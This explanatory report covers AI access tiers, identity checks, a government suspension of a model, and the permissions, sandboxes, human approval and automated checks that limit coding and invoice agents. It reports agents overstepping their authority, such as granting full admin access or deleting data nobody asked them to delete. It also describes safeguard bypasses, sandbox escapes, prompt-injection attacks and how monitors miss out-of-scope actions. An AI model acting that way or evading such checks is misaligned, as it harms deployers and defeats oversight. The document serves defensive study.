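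OpenAI offers two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red is for more advanced work, including authorised security assessments and research into vulnerabilities, and only organisations can apply for it. The tiers unlock different models:

| Models, as of December 2026 | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
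|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
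| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue therefore makes no difference on OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI reviews every application and considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could improve security for others. A large contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

Individuals who apply for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check run by Persona, further "know-your-customer" checks, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

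OpenAI also requires individuals to register a physical security key, a small device that stores a secret login code. The code can't leave the device, so a thief who tricks the owner into revealing a password still can't log in. Existing members had until October 1, 2026, to comply, a month later than the deadline Biometric Update had reported. Members who lose their keys can regain access with a saved recovery code after waiting 48 hours. If they have also lost the recovery code, they may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the protection.

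Organisations go through a separate review, but approval alone doesn't loosen any restrictions. An account administrator must also switch Daybreak on for particular employees or for a particular API project (a part of the account with its own keys), and Daybreak must be active for the individual request.

Suppose the bookkeeping software company gets Blue to look for flaws in its own product. It would create a project for those tests and turn on Daybreak there. The invoice agent would stay in another project with the standard safeguards, because OpenAI forbids using Daybreak in anything that serves customers. The separation also makes sense for security, because an agent that refuses less would be more useful to anyone who hijacked it.

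To use GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation must also register the network addresses its requests will come from, so a stolen key alone shouldn't work from a thief's own computer. Even with Red, some safeguards stay on, and customers may test other people's systems only with explicit permission.

### Anthropic's restricted models

Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose work its safeguards would otherwise block. It also withholds its least restricted models from ordinary customers. Claude Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5, released the same day, but fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. Quartz (2026) describes these partners as separately vetted organisations.

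A developer can examine a few dozen partners much more closely than thousands of applicants. But a short list leaves out many capable defenders, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software, unless a partner happens to check their code. It also doesn't prevent unauthorized access. Outsiders used a contractor's login to reach Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model.

### The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

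Anthropic suspended all customers' access to Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after its release, because of a US government order. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off everyone. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

A US export control directive barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality while people were using the models, so it shut both off for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Fortune (2026) reports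 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the controls were later relaxed.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It mentioned the exploit code in its June 30 account.

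Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, cutting off Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers. But this is Anthropic's own assessment of a technique that embarrassed it. The company also says the government's letter gave no details of the government's concern.

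The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming, so the model is now more restrictive even for customers who weren't involved in the dispute.

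Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process set out in law and based on technical facts. It is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because other models could do the same work. The scale would give governments and companies a shared basis for argument, but the companies whose models are at stake are drafting it.

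The order also showed that account checks are poorly suited to enforcing a rule about nationality. A passport shows the holder's citizenship, but most driving licences don't, and Anthropic accepts either. Agents make enforcement harder because an API key identifies the company that pays for the requests, not the people who benefit from them. Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may have to control who uses the models through internal tools and autonomous agents, and that indirect use by a foreign employee could count as an export. If the workshop's agent had run on Fable 5 in the United States, the order might have covered it just because the bookkeeper was Canadian.

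The bookkeeping software company's agents would have stopped working. It could have switched to Opus 4.8, which remained available, but Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their customer commitments and data rules before switching. The company would also have had to test whether its agents still worked properly on the weaker model.

### Passing access on to others

An identity check is of little use if the customer can sell access to strangers. OpenAI's approval rule, in force since November 2026, covers services that do this openly, such as a website where people choose a model and send it their own requests. The invoice agent needs no approval, but it is less clear whether a bookkeeping product with an open chat box does, because customers could ask it for anything.

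OpenAI can ask resellers that apply for approval how they screen their customers, but illegal resellers won't apply. Anthropic's September cases showed that some already sell stolen access, and OpenAI still has to find those resellers itself. For Daybreak, OpenAI forbids any resale or use on behalf of outside customers. It refers firms that want to build security products for others to a separate partner programme.

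Anthropic's published conditions for Claude Code, *Legal and compliance*, also restrict middlemen. A company may offer Claude Code on its own servers, but it may not modify the program, pay for its users' access to Claude, or resell that access. Each user has to log in with their own account or API key, and Anthropic or an approved cloud provider bills them directly. Anthropic can agree to other terms with a particular company.

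This arrangement ties each user's requests to a known account. It also keeps the user's billing relationship with Anthropic, which has commercial value whether or not it improves security.

### OpenClaw on a Claude subscription

Anthropic sells access to the same models through subscriptions, which have a fixed monthly price and a usage limit, and through its API, which charges for each request. In early 2026, many subscribers connected their accounts to OpenClaw, the free agent described earlier, and left it running day and night. They could get far more work out of a subscription this way than a person typing questions would.

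凤凰网科技 (2026), the technology section of the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that Anthropic first changed a setting on its servers, and OpenClaw and several other outside tools suddenly stopped working with subscriptions. In February, Anthropic's documentation barred builders from offering a Claude login in their own products. When users protested, the company replied that nothing was changing, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex.

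On April 4, Claude subscriptions stopped covering outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw, according to an Anthropic email that a customer posted in the online discussion *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*. Subscribers could keep using the harnesses if they paid extra for the usage. Anthropic offered them a one-time credit and discounts of up to 30% for paying in advance.

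The rules then changed several more times. The guide site claudefa.st, a weak source for a company's policy, reported that by late April OpenClaw's documentation said Anthropic staff had again allowed some use through the command line. In May, VentureBeat reported a plan to give subscribers a separate monthly allowance for agents, worth $20 on the Pro plan and $100 on one of the Max plans. Once the allowance ran out, agents would stop unless the subscriber had agreed to pay API prices. Anthropic announced the start of the new system on June 15 and, according to Ifeng, suspended it two hours later.

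Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirms the pause and states that outside applications "still draw from your subscription limits". Three weeks later, the blog post *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reproduced a warning from Pi, another harness, telling subscribers that outside harnesses did not draw on their plan and that Anthropic would bill them for each unit of text. One user's experience doesn't establish how Anthropic treated everyone, but it does show that the June notice was incomplete.

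On October 7, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. Subscribers can spend them on an outside agent that uses an API key, which is a supported setup, and pay separately only for usage the credits don't cover. The credits didn't change what subscribers can do with an ordinary Claude login.

The table summarises Anthropic's rules for each use. The rule on outside agents comes from the August 2026 version of *Log in to your Claude account*, and the others come from the company's pages after the October change.

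| Use | Can it run on a subscription login? | Who pays, and how |
|---|---|---|
| A subscriber uses Claude Code | Yes | The subscription, up to its limits |
| A subscriber runs their own script with Anthropic's Agent SDK | Yes | The subscription; with an API key, the monthly credits where the plan includes them |
| A subscriber connects an outside agent such as OpenClaw | Only at Anthropic's discretion; it prefers an API key | Possibly the subscriber, at API prices on top of the plan |
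| A company offers its own Claude-based agent to customers | No; it needs an API key or a cloud provider | The company, for each request |
| A company hosts unmodified Claude Code | Yes, if each user logs in themselves | Each user, under their own agreement |

Anthropic allows people to use OpenClaw with an API key but doesn't guarantee that they can use it with a subscription login. Anthropic's *Buy usage bundles* states that prepaid credit also works in outside products that use a Claude account, so the company permits some of these products. It forbids tools that are disguised as Anthropic's own software to get the subscription price, and it may enforce its login rules without warning.

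Cost explains most of this dispute. In its April email, the company blamed tools that "put an outsized strain on our systems" and did not argue that OpenClaw was dangerous. It also offered a discount on running the same agent with the same permissions, which a company worried mainly about safety would be unlikely to do. OpenClaw did have serious security problems at the time, but paying per request did not fix them.

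Anthropic's rule against builders collecting or storing customers' Claude logins has a clearer security benefit, because a service that held thousands of them would be an attractive target. The rule also stops builders from reselling cheap subscriptions, so Anthropic would probably have it even if nobody stole logins.

### How much the checks help

Identity checks make lying harder. An attacker who wants Daybreak Blue needs a government ID, a paid plan and a security key, and after a ban would need someone else's ID to return. Criminals can buy or borrow identities, so some will still get through. Outsiders can't judge how many, because OpenAI's description of Daybreak gives no figures on rejected applications or on misuse by approved customers.

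Honest customers can also run agents that cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute would surely pass any identity check, but in tests with filters against hacking turned off, its agents acted against real people and organisations. Daybreak partly relaxes such filters for approved customers, though OpenAI leaves other safeguards on. Approved customers' agents therefore need limits as much as ordinary customers' agents do.

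These checks only partly protect against stolen accounts. A security key protects a person's login, but an agent usually connects with an API key, which a thief can use because it has to work without anyone touching a device. OpenAI's separate projects limit the damage, since a key stolen from a customer-facing agent doesn't let the thief use the model with reduced refusals. A key stolen from the security team's project would, unless requests are also checked by network address.

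Open-weight models limit what access checks can achieve, because people can download them without being checked. OpenAI acknowledged in February that many models capable of hacking, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and argued that defenders should therefore get its best models first. That is a good reason to approve defenders quickly but a weaker reason to restrict everyone else, since blocking a request does little if the attacker can get the same answer from a downloaded model. Strict checks are easiest to justify for abilities that no freely available model has yet.

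The checks also require honest users to give up some privacy. Anthropic says it uses identity data only to confirm who someone is and doesn't train models on it. Persona holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can look at them when it reviews an appeal. But Persona may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention, and Anthropic's page gives no retention period for the images. For Fable 5, Anthropic also requires customers' data to be stored for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. If the invoice agent used that model, Anthropic would store the suppliers' invoices too.

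Mistakes can be hard to correct. After OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, it removed Daybreak Blue from the affected accounts and apologised. Those users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic gives people several attempts at verification and a form for contacting its staff, and banned users can appeal. Both companies promise to refine the filters that block requests, and Axios reported in June that Anthropic expected fewer harmless requests to be diverted over time.

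Small builders are least able to absorb these costs. A security researcher who works alone, however skilled, can't apply for Daybreak Red, and can't get Blue in a country where OpenAI doesn't offer it. That researcher may be the only person checking a small open-source program that thousands of companies use. OpenAI's free credits are for teams that have already found and fixed flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure, so they don't help a newcomer much. Blue is open to individuals and covers much everyday defensive work, but not on the newest models. For those, the researcher has to join an approved organisation or accept the standard refusals.

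## What keeps a running agent within bounds?

Four kinds of limit can stop a running agent from doing what its deployer doesn't want: narrow permissions, a sandbox, human approval of each action, and an automated action check, in which a second AI system reviews the agent's tool calls. Ordinary software enforces permissions and sandboxes, so they don't depend on the model behaving well. Human approval and automated checks work only if the person or model reviewing each action judges it correctly. In Anthropic's tests, people judged actions badly and an automated check did much better. But in an independent test, the checks in three products approved more than half of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised.

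### Narrow permissions

The simplest limit is to give an agent only the accounts, data and actions its task requires, because it can't misuse access it doesn't have. A harness can add allow, ask and deny rules for individual tools. According to *Choose a permission mode* in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, deny rules apply even in the mode that turns off nearly every other check.

Many programmers instead put their security rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code passes to the model. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce at most 16.6% of such rules, and a comparison with human judgements suggested that the true share was lower. A permission rule can match a command, a file or a web address, but it can't inspect content, so it can't enforce "never commit secrets" (never save passwords in the shared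 code). Similarly, the furniture workshop's bank can cap the amount and restrict the payee, but it can't enforce the rule to pay only invoices that match an order, because it doesn't know what the workshop ordered.

Permissions that are too narrow stop legitimate work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested software that chooses an agent's permissions for each task. When one model chose them, 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The figure was 11% with Claude Haiku 4.5, but that model also left agents with more permissions they didn't need. Permissions for the invoice agent are easier to set because its job hardly changes, so a person can choose them once and correct them after the first few failures.

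### A sandbox

A permission rule determines whether a command may start, while a sandbox limits what the command can reach once it runs. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs by default with network access off, and the operating system typically confines the agent to the current project's folder.

A sandbox covers most of a programming agent's work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. An invoice agent does its important work outside, because the mailbox, the accounting system and the bank all run on other companies' servers. A sandbox can restrict the agent to those servers, so that a malicious program in an attachment can't search the office computers or send files to a stranger. But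 it can't distinguish a proper payment from an improper one, since both use the same permitted connection.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Sandboxes can also fail. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents got online from test systems that were supposed to have no internet access.

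### Human approval

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read files freely but stops before most edits, commands and network requests. The harness shows the user the proposed action and runs it only if the user agrees. A person can catch problems that no rule describes. For example, a bookkeeper reviewing a proposed action may know that a workshop cancelled an order by phone and never updated the record.

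The bookkeeper also needs the right information. A request to "pay timber supplier $840" looks fine even if the account number belongs to a fraudster. The harness should show the account number and say whether it has changed since the last payment. It should take both from the workshop's records, because a hijacked model could describe the payment falsely.

### Automated action checks

As of September 2026, an action in auto mode, Claude Code's counterpart to Auto-review in Codex, went through these steps:

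1. Claude Code applied the user's allow, ask and deny rules. It set aside very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python program.
2. It let the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without further review.
3. A separate model, normally Claude Sonnet 5, made a quick decision on almost everything else, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick decision was to block, the same model considered the action again and reasoned about it before answering.
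5. If it still objected, the agent received a refusal and looked for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code went back to asking the user.

The checking model receives the user's messages, the standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also doesn't receive the results of the agent's tools, so an attacker's instructions in a web page don't reach the checking model directly. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because the role gave far more access than requested.

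The missing information also limits what the checker can catch. If the agent tries to cancel job 312, the checker can't look up whose job it is. On the invoice agent, a similar check could block a change of bank details that the bookkeeper never requested, but it couldn't detect a forged invoice without reading it. If the builder let it read the invoice, the fraudster's hidden text would reach the checker too.

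Users can set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", which tells the agent not to upload its changes. The checker then blocks uploads until the user lifts the limit. But the limit exists only as text in the conversation, so Claude Code can lose it when it shortens a long history. Summer Yue's agent lost the instruction to wait before deleting email in the same way. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

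### All four on the invoice agent

The workshop and its bookkeeping supplier could combine the four limits like this:

| Limit | Setting | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | A mailbox for invoices only; no power to edit suppliers' bank details; payments of up to $2,000, to listed accounts only | Theft of the salary letters; payments to a fraudster's new account | A $6,000 invoice split into three payments |
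| Sandbox | Connections to the model, mailbox, accounting system and bank, and nothing else | A program in an attachment that searches office computers or sends files elsewhere | Anything harmful done through the four permitted connections |
| Human approval | The bookkeeper approves larger payments, and any second payment to the same supplier within a day | Split payments; orders the workshop has cancelled | Errors in small payments; requests the bookkeeper approves without reading |
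| Automated check | A second model compares each payment and outgoing email with the bookkeeper's instructions | Use of the owner's password; an email of price lists to a stranger | A forged invoice that looks like routine work |

Some mistakes get past all four. Suppose the timber supplier sends a reminder a week after the agent paid its $840 invoice, and the agent mistakes the reminder for a new bill. The account is on the list, the amount is small, and the bookkeeper asked the agent to pay invoices. The accounting system could stop the second payment with a rule that nobody can pay for the same order twice. The rule needs only a few lines of ordinary code, and no person or model has to make a judgement.

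### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on two sources. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which thousands of customers use for their own agents. Anthropic can't reliably link one API request to the next, so it judged each call on its own. The second was Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, though nearly all of that work is programming.

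Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience, and they also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action be approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

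Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* was more skeptical, noting that these users don't intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting also don't suggest that users often step in to guard against danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), or because they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five common reasons Anthropic lists mentions a harmful action.

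Claude Code also stopped to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic counts these questions as a form of oversight, but can't say whether the agent asked at the right moments.

On Anthropic's public API, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of tool calls, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The share of calls with human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and staff who checked a sample found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the human-involvement figures as upper bounds, although some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

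The 0.8% is less reassuring than it looks because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent makes many small edits that a programmer can undo. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. The workshop's agent makes four tool calls to pay the $840 invoice, and two of them, the payment and the emailed receipt, are hard or impossible to reverse.

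According to figures Anthropic had by August 2026, Claude Code users granted 97% of requests for approval. Most requests are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, which suggests that they think harder about one large decision than about dozens of small ones. The bookkeeper might likewise check a single list of the day's payments more carefully than a separate request for each.

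Many users had stopped reviewing some actions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule pre-approving certain commands. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every command and another 43% whose rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found similar Python rules at OpenAI, and one employee had pre-approved a command that starts a second copy of Codex without restrictions.

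### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare people with auto mode directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do programming work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

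The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers did worse as they tired of the requests, refusing about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

If an agent proposes 20 such commands, at these rates people stop about 3 (20 × 0.136 = 2.7) and auto mode stops about 18 (20 × 0.89 = 17.8). Late in a long session, people stop only one. Even auto mode lets about two through, and a single command may be enough to erase a database.

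Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the comparison follows from the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

A person reviewing after auto mode would have raised the commands stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). People caught only about 5% of the commands auto mode missed, well below their usual 13.6%, so the two tended to miss the same commands. Two layers of review therefore add less protection than their separate success rates suggest.

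Anthropic paid for this experiment on its own product and published it when announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers' own data was not at risk. A programmer might read requests more carefully when the company's real database is at risk, or less carefully when nobody is evaluating the work. The experiment also provides little evidence about a bookkeeper who approves five payments a day and knows the suppliers.

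The choice of commands probably also helped auto mode, because clearly dangerous commands are the easiest for a checker to recognise. Agents often cause trouble with commands that would be fine in another context.

### Less obvious dangers

Anthropic had earlier tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's staff wanted. The checker missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

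The same version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. A stricter checker would miss fewer harmful actions, but it would interrupt more harmless work, and users might then go back to skipping the checks. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems.

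Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. In a two-week pilot, it gave Anthropic some of the attacks that its check had missed, and Anthropic strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the surrounding system. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic hadn't received. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to evade the check, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

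Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to grade each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary use than the experiment was, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or experience. Because the figures cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how often such harm occurs overall.

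In August, Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed to the 11% it missed. No attack in Trajectory Labs' commissioned test had succeeded against auto mode, but Willison asked for more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. He worried that a software package's instructions could tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing the code. The command would look like a normal step, much like the one in Johann Rehberger's successful attack later that month. Willison prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm.

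### An independent test

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the automated checks in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code stop an agent from doing more than the user authorised (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). They didn't include human reviewers, so they didn't repeat Anthropic's comparison.

Each agent received 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files, with an answer key that listed what it was allowed to change. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files. The agent also proposed deleting another person's files, and the check approved the proposal.

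The researchers then ran the checks on the same actions again, first with the original request and then with a sentence stating the permitted scope, such as which owner's files the agent could delete.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved during the tasks | Approved on a second check, same request | Approved with the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 67% | 8% |
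| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 80% | 20% |

Rerunning the check changed Claude Code's rate on its 24 actions from 54% to 67%, so the exact figure means little, but the improvement with a stated scope is much too large to be chance. The checks also blocked fewer authorised actions once they had the extra sentence. With Claude Code, the share blocked fell from 42% to 2%.

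These figures are consistent with Anthropic's 89%. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A person with the same information might have approved many of them too. The tasks were deliberately vague, so the rates would probably be lower for users who give precise instructions.

A stronger checking model didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol approved 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions when the researchers used it in place of Codex's usual checking model, which approved 77 in the same test. Stating the scope also helped the agents. In 384 new runs with the extra sentence, they never proposed an out-of-scope action, and Claude Code left the system in the correct state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. But the researchers copied the scope from the answer key, and real users will forget to state parts of it.

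An agent can fill such gaps by asking, but Anthropic's documentation says auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. Precise instructions therefore matter more. If the bookkeeper tells the agent to "clear the overdue invoices", neither the agent nor a check can detect from that instruction that the workshop is disputing one of them. The bookkeeper could restrict the task to undisputed invoices from listed suppliers and mark the disputes in the accounting system, where the agent can find them.

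### Who chooses the default

The company that makes the harness chooses the default settings for a new user's agent, and many users never change them. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional preview on March 24, 2026, and opened it to all Claude Code users on July 10, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic extended that default on September 28 to every plan for people working in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to its changelog (2026). In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps.

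Anthropic mainly argues that the old default had stopped protecting people, because users approved nearly everything or turned the checks off. It also wants agents to work longer without interruption. Users at businesses that adopted auto mode delivered about 25% more code changes, though keen users may have adopted it first. Anthropic earns more when customers use its models more, so it had a commercial reason for the change as well as a safety one.

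Users can still choose Manual mode, and a company's administrator can set the starting mode or remove auto mode for everyone. Anthropic can also switch auto mode off from its own servers. A project's own settings file can't turn on auto mode or the mode that skips the checks. But it can start a terminal session in a mode that lets the agent edit and delete files in the project folder without asking, even if the user's own default is stricter, so it is worth checking the mode before starting work on a stranger's project.

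As of May 2026, according to OpenAI's documentation, Codex sent approval requests to the user by default, but the user could choose Auto-review instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this option changes who reviews a request but leaves the sandbox the same. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed to leave the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases, so a person had to answer only three requests.

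In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. Those cases involved the kind of serious harm Auto-review is meant to stop, such as leaking data, weakening security or permanently destroying something. In Yang and colleagues' test, by contrast, Codex approved 93% of out-of-scope actions. They found that Auto-review sometimes recognised that the user hadn't authorised an action but approved it anyway, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, since testers misled it into approving commands.

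Microsoft sells its controls to the company that deploys the agents. Its Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own identity, with access that can expire. If the workshop's agent had its own login instead of the bookkeeper's, the accounting system could give it fewer powers, and the owner could cancel it without locking the bookkeeper out. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* (2026) describes blocking an agent's actions in response to warning signs such as an unusual sign-in. Agent 365, which administrators use to manage their agents, became generally available on May 1, and Microsoft (2026) said it would let them set policies on what agents may do. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Microsoft's New Security Tools Can Restrict AI Agents That Go Off Track* that the company had announced more such controls. Microsoft's controls suit firms with an IT department,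 which a workshop of twelve people is unlikely to have.

### Builders who use only the API

A builder who calls a model directly through the API gets neither auto mode nor Auto-review, and has to supply the permissions, the sandbox, the approval screen and any automated check. OpenAI has published the code for Auto-review, which builders can reuse.

Anthropic's Agent SDK includes Claude Code's permission system, but its starting mode has changed repeatedly. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for some Agent SDK sessions, including those that reach Claude through another cloud provider. On October 16 it changed them back. As of November 12, Agent SDK sessions started in Manual mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A builder who relies on the default could get different safeguards after an update, and setting the mode explicitly avoids this.

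Manual mode is a poor fit for an invoice agent that works while the office is empty, because nobody is there to answer its approval requests. Claude Code has another mode for such cases that refuses every action that would otherwise need approval. The bookkeeping software company could pre-approve reading the invoice mailbox and looking up orders. It could also add a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call, to compare every payment with its order.

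The company also has to decide what happens if the hook crashes. If it has pre-approved payments and uses the hook only to stop bad ones, a crash could let a bad payment through. To avoid this, the company can use a setting Anthropic added on October 8 that blocks the action if the hook crashes. It could also leave payments off the pre-approved list, so that a payment goes ahead only if the hook approves it.

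The workshop can't inspect or change any of this code, but the limits it sets at its bank will still apply if the hook fails or the bookkeeping company changes models.

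## Who can see what an agent is doing?

The agent builder usually sees the most, because its harness runs the tool calls. The model developer sees the text of each request but often can't tell which requests belong to the same job. Banks, shops and other outsiders see the least, and many agents give them no sign that they are dealing with a program. At the end of 2025, only one of 30 prominent agents signed its web requests so that a website could verify where they came from.

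### One payment, four views

Suppose the furniture workshop's agent pays the timber supplier's $840 invoice, and the bookkeeping software company hosts the agent and logs everything. Each party then sees a different part of the job:

| Step | Model developer | Agent builder | Workshop | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | The invoice text, in a request from the builder's account | The text, plus when the email arrived and whose mailbox it was in | The email, if someone opens it | Nothing |
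| Look up the order | Whatever order details the harness passes on | The call and the accounting system's full answer | The order in its own records | Nothing |
| Pay | The tool call and the reply "payment sent" | The tool call and the bank's full reply | A line on the bank statement | A payment order with a valid login |
| Email a receipt | The text of the receipt | The text and whether it was delivered | A copy in the sent folder | Nothing |

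If the supplier says the money never arrived, the bank can show which account received it. The workshop needs the builder's log to learn why the agent chose that account. The developer may also have the text in that log, but the workshop has no account with the developer and may not know which model the agent uses.

### Why developers lose track of a job

Making the $840 payment takes five requests to the model. Anthropic reports that it has "no reliable way" to link separate API requests into sessions, partly because it knows little about how customers build their agents.

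In a job this small, matching the requests would be fairly easy, because each one repeats the conversation so far. It gets harder when the harness shortens the history or gives parts of the job to other agents that each start a new conversation. The requests also arrive through the bookkeeping company's account, mixed with requests from its other customers' agents.

Some harm is visible only across several requests. If the agent splits a $6,000 invoice into three $2,000 payments and makes them in separate runs, each looks like an ordinary payment within the limit. The builder can search its log for repeated payments to one supplier. Anthropic can do something similar in Claude Code, where it built the harness and can follow a whole session.

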